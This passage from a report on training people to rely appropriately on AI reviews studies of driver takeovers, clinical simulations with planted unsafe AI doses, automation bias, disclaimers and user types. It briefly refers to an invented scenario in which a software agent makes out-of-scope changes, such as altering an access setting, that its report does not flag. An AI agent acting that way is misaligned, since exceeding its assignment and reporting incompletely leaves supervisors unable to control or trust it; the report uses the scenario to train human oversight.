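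A faster takeover is not always better. A driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds and swerves into the next lane has done worse than one who takes four seconds and checks the mirror. Average takeover times in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of this research. Drivers react faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when another task occupies them, so results from different experiments are hard to compare.

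*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. Participants who had experience of takeovers and were familiar with automated vehicles were less likely to take over unsafely. However, "unsafe" here meant slow to react, so the study has the same limitation.

These drivers also had a clear signal to act. The agent's report in the invented scenario contains no warning, and a diagnostic tool that misses a bleed gives none either. Experiments on responding to an alarm therefore provide little evidence about whether simulation helps people notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

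*Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with* (Miller, 2022) proposes an experiment in which drivers would learn to use an unfamiliar driver-assistance system in a simulator. Some would face only routine situations, and others would also face extreme ones, such as icy roads and sudden obstacles. The training would include failures in which the system misses a hazard or reacts to one that isn't there, and cases where it protects the driver from something a person could not have seen or avoided. Everyone would return about a month later for a test on both familiar and new situations.

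Miller expects the extreme scenarios to give drivers a more accurate picture of the system and to help them even in routine driving. The paper reports no results. Its design addresses two weaknesses of the earlier experiments by testing retention and transfer to new situations. The rescues matter too, because without them drivers may resist the system when it is right. Miller cites drivers unfamiliar with anti-lock brakes who were surprised by how the brakes behaved and inadvertently kept them from working.

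### Clinical exercises with AI advice

A simulation can be as simple as a written case with a chatbot. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot course in which 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. They then rated how much the AI had influenced them. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and no more or less accurate for the other 94. Students whose initial rankings were weakest gained the most.

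The overall gain does not show that the lecture worked, because every student had attended it. Some might have improved by thinking about the case a second time. The ratings of influence are more useful to a trainer. Students whose accuracy rose or fell rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but did not seem to know whether the change was for the better.

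The researchers recommend combining such cases with a teacher-led debriefing. The teacher can use the two rankings to point out a correct diagnosis that a student moved down after consulting the chatbot, and ask what evidence in the case justified the move. If the student can cite only the chatbot's confident wording, that helps the student understand how the error happened.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more realistic exercise. The researchers placed 38 intensive-care physicians one at a time in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that supposedly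 came from an AI system. The researchers had written these doses and made them dangerously high or low for two of the six patients. The physicians chose their doses again and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have prevented the error. Asking for help is an acceptable response that many experiments don't allow. Junior physicians asked for it far more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In some of the unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script to try to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

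These physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad than most participants in earlier experiments, but they had several advantages. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, on new patients. Some of the 29% may reflect reasonable disagreement, since the best doses for sepsis are uncertain. All the physicians went through the same exercise once, so the experiment did not test training.

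The study by Festor and colleagues shows what a trainer can observe in a realistic setting. Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings for half of the physicians. These physicians looked more often at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but when a recommendation was unsafe, they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that physicians did not investigate why a recommendation might be unsafe. Many may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient. In a debriefing, a trainer could use such a recording to ask a physician who had accepted an unsafe dose which reading would have shown that it was unsafe.

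### How realistic a simulation needs to be

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real situation. It costs money, and the driving experiments suggest that trainers should pay for it selectively. Drivers who trained with a headset and a racing wheel were as well prepared as those who trained in a mock-up of a car. Practising with a game controller was enough for drivers to take over quickly, but they steered more steadily at first if they had practised with a wheel and pedals. However, 43% of those who used the more realistic controls reported moderate or severe disorientation, compared with 19% of those who used the game controller.

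A simulation needs to be realistic only in the parts the skill depends on. For someone who supervises a software agent, these are the log, the controls and the deadline, and a hospital can reproduce all three on an ordinary computer with a copy of its software. A physician learning to question a tool's reading of a scan needs the real display and a plausible patient history, but may not need a mannequin. A mannequin is more useful if the trainer wants to see whether the physician goes back to examine the patient.

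Live simulations can take far more staff time than screen-based cases. Festor's exercise took about an hour per physician and needed at least two staff, one to play the nurse and one to record the answers. A hospital that trained 60 physicians this way would need about 120 hours of staff time. If the physicians instead worked through cases alone at a screen and then discussed them for an hour in groups of six, one trainer could hold all the debriefings in 10 hours. No study discussed here compares the two formats for decisions about AI advice, so the hospital would not know whether physicians learned less from the screen-based cases.

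Hawley argues that the design of the instruction often matters more than the realism of the equipment. After the Patriot incidents, he and his colleagues set up a demonstration in which expert operators coached crews closely through prepared exercises. The *Armed Forces Journal* article describes the results as positive but gives no figures. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the coaching, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

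There is little evidence that simulation training transfers to real work. Rosen and colleagues argue that practice in a realistic setting makes transfer more likely, but they present a method without testing it. The driving experiments tested people in simulators, and Sportillo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to repeat the test in real cars. Miller cites one 2014 study in which simulator training improved the real driving of healthy older people, but driving is a different skill from supervising an automated car. The later Patriot tests are discouraging, since crews who had practised the known failures still had trouble with unfamiliar ones.

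A hospital could test the agent scenario by randomly choosing half of its supervisors to take the training and counting how many out-of-scope changes each group catches in real work. Ordinary work may not provide enough cases. If 20 supervisors each review 10 tasks a week, and the agent exceeds its assignment in one task out of 200, there would be one such change a week across the hospital, or about 13 per group in six months. If the trained group caught 10 and the untrained group 6, the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital would have to run the comparison for years, or plant more out-of-scope changes in a separate copy of the software and mix those tasks with the supervisors' usual work.

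## Teaching users their duties and their own biases

In the agent scenario, a trainee might spot the changed access setting but think she has no right to delay the messages. She needs a clearer idea of her job rather than more lessons about the software. Another trainee may know both the software and the job but trust the agent's report because the last hundred were accurate.

Training can therefore cover what the system cannot do, what the user must do, and how the user's own judgement is likely to go wrong. For the tool that reads head scans, a trainer might say:

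| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's limits | "The tool misses 40% of small bleeds on scans from the new scanner." |
| The user's duties | "Look at the scan yourself before you discharge a patient, and call the radiologist if you are unsure." |
| The user's biases | "After a run of correct results you will probably look less carefully, especially when the tool finds nothing." |

### Two videos for drivers

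Training for drivers of partly automated cars mostly teaches the limits of the automation. In the thesis *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) compared this approach with teaching drivers their duties. The cars combine adaptive cruise control with lane keeping assistance, which steers, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Owner's manuals list many situations in which the systems may fail, and DeGuzman doubted that drivers could remember them all.

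She made two videos, each about eight minutes long. Both explained what the systems do and how far their sensors reach. The limitation-focused video then went through 41 situations in which one of the systems might fail. The responsibility-focused video showed only two and played each twice. In one, a slower car cuts in while the driver is looking at a phone, and the cars collide. In the replay, the driver is watching the road and brakes in time.

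DeGuzman first tested the videos online with 62 Canadian drivers. They saw 16 dashcam clips before and after watching one of the videos, and again several weeks later, and said what they would do in each situation if both systems were on. The driver needed to take over in half of the clips. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told these clips from the others. Right after the training, however, people who had seen the long list leaned towards taking control whether or not they needed to. This difference had disappeared by the later session.

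The list also put some people off. Among people who had never used the systems, 44% of those who saw the list became less interested in using them, compared with 13% of all other participants, though the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. More dangerously, two people who saw the list said they would feel more comfortable doing other things at the wheel in situations that were not on it.

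These results only show what people said they would do. DeGuzman then tested 40 drivers in a simulator, in three groups of 13 or 14. Two groups each watched a different one of the videos, and the third had no training. Every driver had an attention monitor, which showed a warning after they had looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. A tablet beside the wheel offered a distracting task, similar to searching for a song. Each driver met eight hazards, and in four of them the cruise control could not brake hard enough to prevent a crash. Half of the hazards involved a car changing lanes, which both videos had covered, and the other half involved braking vehicles, which neither video had mentioned.

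Before any sign of a hazard appeared, drivers who had seen the responsibility-focused video made 75% fewer long glances (three seconds or more) at the tablet than untrained drivers (95% confidence interval 35% to 90%), and 65% fewer than drivers who had seen the limitation-focused list (4% to 87%). Both estimates are imprecise. As a hazard developed, the responsibility-focused group also spent more time than the limitation-focused group looking at signs of it, such as a car closing in on a slow truck.

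According to the thesis, they also took over earlier than both other groups. But the journal article on the experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman et al., 2024), reports that drivers with responsibility-focused training and drivers with no training both took over faster than those who had seen the list. On that analysis, the list slowed drivers down, and responsibility-focused training made them no faster than having no training.

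Training had no significant effect on whether drivers took over or on how close they came to the vehicle in front. There were only 16 collisions, too few to compare the groups. The experiment shows that the responsibility-focused video changed where people looked, but not that it made them safer. It is also unclear whether the message about responsibility caused the change, because that video showed a crash and how to avoid it, while the other showed long lists with pictures. A vivid film about two limits might have worked just as well without mentioning duties.

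### Whether constant monitoring is enough

Seeing a hazard does not help a driver who expects the system to deal with it. This weakens the argument for leaving a list of the system's limits out of training, which is that a driver who always watches the road will see a stationary car ahead, whether or not she knows that cruise control may ignore it. DeGuzman describes a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues in which drivers attended a lesson on the system's limits and received reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When they approached an inflatable car in their lane, 30% failed to avoid it. In interviews afterwards, many of these drivers said they had trusted or expected the system to handle it.

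Those drivers had been taught the system's limits and reminded to monitor it. They also needed a rule for when to act, such as braking wherever they would brake in an ordinary car. DeGuzman's approach comes close to such a rule, because it tells drivers not to rely on the system for evasive action.

Knowing particular limits still helps. DeGuzman cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who knew that cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one. In her own simulator experiment, the odds of preparing for a lane change, for example by moving a foot towards the brake, were almost five times as high for drivers who had seen the responsibility-focused video as for untrained drivers. Drivers who had seen the video were no more likely to prepare for the braking hazards, which it had left out. She suggests combining training on responsibility with training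 on particular limits. This might also avoid discouraging people from using the system. She cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which drivers who learned about their role as well as the limits used cruise control more than drivers who learned only the basics and the limits.

Outside driving, constant monitoring can take as long as doing the work without AI. Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and a personnel officer needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take her 33 hours, and the ranking would save her no time. She has to choose whom to check, so she needs to know where the software tends to fail.

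The argument works best for driving because most drivers can recognise a hazard without help and brake at once. Even for driving, it assumes that people can stay attentive. DeGuzman's test drives lasted about six and a half minutes each, so they cannot show whether an eight-minute video would keep a driver attentive through a three-hour motorway journey.

### Teaching people about automation bias

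Telling people how their judgement fails might help them notice when they have stopped checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes experiments on this with students in a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated monitor announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and the map were always right but the monitor was sometimes wrong.

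Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that people make with such a monitor. In an omission error, the user misses an event because the monitor did not announce it. In a commission error, the user follows a wrong instruction from the monitor, although other information contradicts it. In the first experiment, students with the monitor missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. But the monitor helped when it was right, and students who had it responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 out of 100, against 83.7 for students without it).

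A second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, compared three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they had to. The third group was also told that they had to check, but first learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, how this leads to omission and commission errors, and how to prevent those errors.

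| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the mildest instruction. Telling people they must check, without the explanation, made no significant difference. Neither did the word "Verify", which half of the students saw beside every instruction from the monitor, or having a partner who shared the duty to watch.

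Even the students who had learned about automation bias followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they made about as many omission errors as everyone else. One possible reason is that an instruction from the monitor reminds people of the lesson, but nothing reminds them to look when the monitor is silent. Similarly, in the Berlin experiments, practice on one kind of failure did not protect people against the other. To catch problems that a tool misses, a physician probably needs a fixed routine as well as the lesson, such as looking at the same parts of every scan in the same order.

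Skitka's results also don't include how often each group ignored correct instructions, so it's unclear whether the lesson made the students more discerning or only more suspicious.

### Accountability for accuracy and for speed

An organisation can also make people justify their decisions, in the hope that they will check more carefully. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises a later flight simulation by Skitka's group, in which people who were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They checked the system's recommendations more often and made better decisions.

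What users have to answer for probably affects whether they check an AI system's output. Having to justify their accuracy gives them a reason to check, but many jobs also require them to justify their speed, and every check takes time. A hospital may teach physicians that they answer for every diagnosis, then send them a weekly chart of how long their patients waited. If nobody ever asks the physicians about the AI results they accepted, the chart will probably influence them more than the training.

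*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots in simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Here too, making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

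Mosier and colleagues found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only when they searched the data afterwards. It may not be causal, because careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so it does not establish that training should instil this feeling. Pilots already have to answer for their flying as part of their profession, so an experimenter's request may have added little, whereas a student who expects no consequences has more room to change.

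The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing information they had expected but that was not there. People who have to justify a decision afterwards may therefore sincerely describe checks that could not have happened. A trainer who wants to know what a user checked should look at a log or recording as well as asking her.

### Whether working with AI weakens the sense of responsibility

People can accept responsibility for a system's results without thinking ahead about what might go wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* calls this forethought the "sense of responsibility", as distinct from legal liability and moral blame, and argues that AI weakens it. It describes a study of when drivers would take back control of a self-driving car. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take over. Drivers generally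 accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over in an emergency.

This suggests that getting users to agree that they are responsible may change little. It is weak evidence that AI reduced their sense of responsibility, because there was no comparison with people driving ordinary cars. Skitka found a more direct link to mistakes. Students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission and commission errors. But this analysis included only 39 students, and some may have agreed because they had noticed how much they relied on the monitor.

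Feeling less responsible is sometimes accurate. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a user contributes little to decisions when the system is much better than she is. If she feels that she hardly influences the outcome, she may be right, and if she is, teaching her to feel more responsible would give her a false belief. Training should correct the feeling only when it doesn't match what she can do. A physician who can overrule the tool and has time to look at the scan should not think of the diagnosis as the tool's decision.

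### Two instructions for choosing job applicants

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their responsibility makes them check an AI system's assessments of job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each one's suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

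Everyone read how to use the dashboard. One group also read that an AI system had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that checking all the relevant information was essential. Another group read that European data protection law restricts purely automated decisions, that they had to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the choice. This group also expected to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

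People who had read about errors checked more than those who had read only the basic instructions, and thought they had made better decisions. People who had read about their responsibility did not check more, though they had apparently taken in the message. They rated feeling responsible higher as a reason for checking than the others did, with an average of 3.5 out of 5 against 2.6 in the group with basic instructions.

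Checking seems to have helped. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Some of this may be because conscientious participants were both more willing to open pages and better at choosing applicants.

Both texts told people to check, but only the one about errors gave them a reason to expect mistakes. Skitka's students likewise made fewer commission errors when they learned why checking mattered, but not when they learned only that they had to check. DeGuzman's responsibility-focused video also gave a reason, by showing what happens when a driver looks away. Teaching a duty may therefore work better if the trainer shows an error that someone caught by doing it. No experiment discussed here tests this in isolation, and an experiment with groups of about 30 students reading a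 page of instructions may have failed to detect a modest effect of responsibility.

### Warnings at the moment of use

Most people who use a chatbot never take a course on it, and the only instruction they get may be a line near the answer telling them to check it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared such a disclaimer with two other ways of making people think about an answer. They recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again.

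One group saw the advice unaltered, and a second saw it with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not have the full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model was uncertain about. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

On the logic questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance. With it, people followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. The other two measures helped people resist wrong advice, but people also tended to follow less of the correct advice. On the jars, none of the three measures improved appropriate reliance.

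The difference between the tasks may come from what people could check. Someone who rereads a logic question can test whether the advice follows from the text, but looking again at a photograph of a jar does not reveal the beans in the middle. This would not explain why the word "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students, who could check perfectly accurate gauges. But they also had to keep a moving target centred, while Bo's participants could stop and think.

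A disclaimer that appears below every answer does not help users tell which answers are wrong. Bo and colleagues suggest that users may learn to ignore it, known as alarm fatigue, and that it may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants answered only four questions, typically in about ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show how people react after seeing the disclaimer many times. More recent evidence from physicians in Lahore supports warnings that vary with the case. Cues that included a traffic-light rating of each recommendation improved the physicians' diagnoses.

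### Responsibility without ability

Telling users that they are responsible takes an organisation almost no effort, and the organisation can cite the message in its defence after an accident. If users have no time to check, the message doesn't help them do so and only makes them easier to blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. This can happen even when users accept the message. In the experiment on job applicants, participants felt more responsible but checked no more than before, so they would have had less of an excuse for the same mistakes.

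This objection is strongest where users cannot check. DeGuzman's drivers were able to fulfil their duty because they could look up at any moment, and those who had learned about their responsibility made fewer long glances at the tablet. A clear duty can also help a user resist pressure from others. A physician who wants to wake the radiologist at three in the morning is in a stronger position if the hospital's instructions require it.

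A duty is realistic only if users have time for it, and a hospital can measure how long it takes before teaching it. If looking at a scan properly takes four minutes and a physician orders 15 scans in a shift, the duty takes an hour. The hospital then has to free that hour or narrow the duty, for example to scans from the new scanner and patients whose symptoms don't fit the tool's result. If it does neither, physicians will have to skip some checks, and because the duty is written down, each omission will look like their fault.

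## Fitting instruction to different users

The time a duty takes depends on who carries it out. An experienced radiologist may check a head scan in one minute, while a physician in her first year may need ten and still be unsure what she has seen. A lesson that suits one of them may bore or confuse the other. Many differences between users could matter for training, each for its own reason:

| Difference | How it could affect reliance on AI | Possible change to the training |
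|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the task | A novice who suspects an error may not know the right answer | More practice in the task itself |
| Knowledge of AI | Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers won't expect invented references | An explanation of typical errors |
| Overconfidence | A user who overrates her own skill rejects correct advice | Feedback on her results and the tool's |
| Readiness to think hard | A user who dislikes effort skips explanations and optional checks | Exercises that require an answer before the advice appears |
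| Proneness to complacency | A user stops checking when other work is pressing | Practice with competing tasks |
| Age | Eyesight, reaction time or experience with software may differ | Depends on which of these applies |
| Language | Reading the output slowly leaves less time to check it | Plain wording or translation |
| Disability | A user may be unable to perceive a warning or operate a control | The same information or control in another form |

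Researchers have studied some differences between users much more than others, and have mostly looked at how these differences affect reliance on AI rather than how they affect training.

### Experience and wrong advice

The clearest results are about expertise in the task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that was presented as real. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

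| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Three groups of radiologists with different levels of experience rated mammograms almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that experience made no difference. Wrong suggestions affected the very experienced group least, but even these radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong. They had over 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Hospitals should therefore train senior staff too, although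 this group had only five radiologists, too few to show how much less wrong suggestions affect experienced staff.

The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't separate the harm from wrong suggestions from the benefit of right ones. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from a commercial AI product and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

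Without the AI, inexperienced radiologists were certain in 63% of their ratings that these harmless structures were not aneurysms. With the AI's marks, the figure fell to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced radiologists and stayed at 63% among the very experienced.

However, the inexperienced radiologists also had the most to gain from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Teaching them only to be more suspicious of the AI might remove that benefit. Eight of the ten false marks were on bends in a blood vessel or on small widenings where an artery branches off, so it would be better to teach novices to tell these from aneurysms. The very experienced group would gain little from this lesson because the false marks hardly affected them.

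People may also make the same mistake for different reasons. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up the AI's marks even where they doubted there was an aneurysm, and more anatomy lessons would not change that.

### When guidance gets in the way

Novices may need a different kind of lesson as well as more practice. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed research in which teaching methods that worked very well for inexperienced learners did not help experienced ones or even held them back.

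Kalyuga, in *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, explains this by the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. According to Sánchez, it can hold about four items. A novice who has to work out every step of a diagnosis soon reaches that limit, and step-by-step guidance does some of that work for her. An expert already knows the steps as a single familiar pattern. If the lesson spells them out, she has to compare them with what she would have done anyway, which leaves less attention for whatever is new.

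These reviews are about teaching in general, so their application to AI tools is an inference. For the tool that misses small bleeds on scans from the new scanner, a trainer could prepare two versions of the same lesson:

| Part of the lesson | Version for novices | Version for experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The trainer works through a missed bleed and points out where it is, how it differs from healthy tissue and what the tool reported | The user reads an unmarked scan and predicts whether the tool will get it right |
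| Main point | A labelled pair of scans shows a bleed that the tool found and a similar one that it missed, followed by the error rates | One sentence gives the error rates: 40% of small bleeds missed on the new scanner and 5% elsewhere |
| Practice | Three cases with part of the reasoning filled in, then three without help | Six cases without help, including some from the new scanner that the tool reads correctly |
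| Final test | 20 new scans | The same 20 scans |

The version for novices withdraws its guidance during practice because it would otherwise stop suiting them as they improved. Both versions include the tool's error rates, since even a radiologist with 20 years' experience reading scans has no way of knowing how a new tool fails.

### Overconfidence, effort and complacency

Users can also misjudge their own expertise. Suppose a trainer gives a physician 20 scans to diagnose without the tool. She thinks she got 18 right, but she got 15, and the tool got 17 of the same scans right. Unless something about a case favors her judgment, she should prefer the tool's answer, but she believes her own is more likely to be right. Showing her the three numbers corrects the belief that leads her to reject good advice.

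Her colleague got 18 right and estimated 14. He underrated himself, and a general warning that people overrate themselves would make that worse. The trainer should give each of them their own results, broken down by type of case, because the physician may still be better than the tool at reading scans from the new scanner. The overconfidence of AI-literate ChatGPT users suggests that teaching people about AI is no substitute for this feedback.

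Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thinking "need for cognition". Users with little of it may not read long explanations or make optional checks, so it may help to require them to give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. But thinking harder does not supply missing knowledge. Sánchez reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failures about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results.

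Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, tried to measure how prone people are to complacency. They gave 475 online participants ten statements about automation, some about using it to reduce workload and others about keeping watch over it. Only the statements about keeping watch were significantly related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, so answers to these statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people said they would check. The researchers did not observe actual behavior.

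That is too little to justify sending someone to a special course. Merritt and colleagues also cite research in which both experts and novices became complacent, depending on whether they had other tasks to do. A hospital would probably learn more by recording how often a physician opens the scan on a busy evening.

Some people believe that automation either works perfectly or is broken, and in earlier research these people lost more trust than others after seeing an error. A wrong answer planted in training might therefore make most users more careful but lead these users to give up on the tool. Following the error with a run of ordinary cases may be especially important for them, though no study discussed here has tested this.

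### Sorting users into types

Two papers from 2026 propose more elaborate ways of distinguishing users. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university about how they use language models for writing, and assigned each of them to one of four types:

- **Strategic** users (34.3%) decide what to use the model for and check what it produces.
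- **Instrumental** users (30.9%) give it limited jobs, such as rephrasing a sentence.
- **Dialogic** users (30.4%) develop ideas in a back-and-forth with it.
- **Dependent** users (4.5%) hand over the writing and change little.

Students who knew more about AI were less likely to be dependent. Each extra point on a seven-point AI literacy scale was associated with 89% lower odds of being dependent rather than strategic, though this estimate is imprecise because only 17 students were dependent. Students who had used AI a lot had higher odds of being dependent, so trainers should not assume that frequent users know a lot about AI.

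Because the survey tested no intervention, it can't show that teaching dependent students about AI would make them strategic. The link may also partly reflect the wording of the questions, since students who say they can detect a model's errors will probably also say they check for them. Hossain recommends tailoring support to students' AI literacy and to how much they value AI, but this recommendation is untested.

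The types also overlap. Statistical tests could not clearly separate instrumental from dialogic users, who together made up 61% of the students. About 13% of those who answered an open question refused to use AI on principle, but the questionnaire classified such students as strategic users. In interviews, students described becoming less dependent over several semesters, so a teacher who grouped them by type in their first year would soon need to regroup them.

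Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, tested an intervention, but only on language models. Their method uses a profile of the fields in which the user has strong, partial or weak expertise. The model answers directly in the strong fields and adds warnings in the weak ones, because professionals may drift into neighboring fields where they feel comfortable but cannot reliably judge the answers.

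The researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions with invented user profiles. In the main test, when the profile described a researcher in language technology, the model added warnings to 1 of 30 questions about computing and to all 30 about medicine and law. When the profile described a literature professor, the model added warnings to all 30 computing questions and to none of the 30 about philosophy and history. The models can evidently adjust their warnings to a profile, but nobody has shown that this helps people make better decisions.

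The language researcher had partial knowledge of both psychology and econometrics, the statistics of economic data, but the model added warnings to 22 of 30 psychology questions and only 1 of 30 on econometrics. Yang and Ma see this as a sign that the method responds to a question's content. It may also be a weakness, because a researcher who knows statistics could easily overrate her grasp of econometrics. A user who overrates herself will also list too many fields as strong in her profile and so receive fewer warnings. The design includes a check that compares each request with the profile, but only a trial with real users could show whether this catches overconfidence.

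### When tailoring is justified

None of these studies shows that different users need different lessons. The radiologists in Dratsch's study differed in how much wrong suggestions misled them, but one lesson might have helped all of them equally. Tailoring the content is justified if the training affects users differently, but not if they differ only in how well they perform before it.

A trial can test this by randomly assigning people with different amounts of experience to receive the lesson or not. The analysis then fits an equation with an interaction term:

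Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂E + b₃(T × E) + error

Y is the person's score on a later test, T is 1 for people who had the lesson and 0 for the others, and E is years of experience. The coefficient b₂ shows how much higher experienced people score without the lesson. The effect of the lesson on someone with E years of experience is

b₁ + b₃E

If b₃ is zero, everyone gains b₁ points whatever their experience. If it is not, the lesson's value depends on who takes it.

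In an invented example, a lesson raises a beginner's score by 6 points, and this effect falls by 2 points with each year of experience, so it is 6 − 2E points for someone with E years. Without the lesson, beginners score 60, and scores rise by 3 points with each year of experience.

| Years of experience | Score without the lesson | Score with the lesson | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
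| 1 | 63 | 67 | +4 |
| 3 | 69 | 69 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 71 | −4 |

The lesson helps people with less than three years of experience and harms those with more. A hospital that gave it to everyone might find no average benefit and drop it, although its newest staff needed it. If b₃ were zero, the scores of people with five years' experience would rise from 75 to 81, and a separate lesson for them would waste effort, even though they started 15 points ahead.

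Starting level is a poor guide to how much people learn. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 8,776 results from research on learning. What people knew beforehand correlated at 0.534 with what they knew afterwards, but at only −0.059 with how much they gained. An average near zero doesn't rule out large effects in both directions for particular lessons. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, places the expertise reversal effect in a line of research going back to the 1960s on how the best teaching method depends on the learner. A hospital would have to test its own lesson to find out whether people who start with more knowledge gain more or less from it.

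A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare the results. In Kim's experiment, the AI's false marks significantly changed the ratings of inexperienced radiologists (p = 0.002) but not those of very experienced ones (p = 0.59). This doesn't establish that the groups differed, because with three people in each, one p-value may fall below the usual threshold and the other above it by chance. Dratsch and colleagues compared their groups directly and found that inexperienced radiologists followed the simulated AI significantly more than either of the other groups did when it suggested too high a category.

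Comparing a lesson's effects on experienced and inexperienced staff takes many more people than measuring its average effect. If half of the staff are experienced, the estimated difference between the effects on the two groups has twice the standard error of the estimated average effect. A trial that needs 100 people to measure the average effect would therefore need 400 to measure the difference equally precisely.

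Even then, the dividing line would be approximate. If the true benefit to a beginner could be anywhere from 3 to 9 points, and it still shrinks by 2 points with each year of experience, the lesson might stop helping at any point between one and a half and four and a half years. The straight line also cannot continue forever. At ten years it would predict that the lesson makes people's results 14 points worse, which is not credible unless the trial included staff with that much experience.

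### Pretests and demographic labels

Years of experience are easy to look up but may not reflect the relevant skill, since a physician may have worked for five years and seldom looked at a head scan. A short pretest can measure that skill directly. The physician might diagnose ten scans alone, then see the tool's results, some of them wrong, and decide again. The pretest needs wrong results because Dratsch's groups performed similarly when all the suggestions were right.

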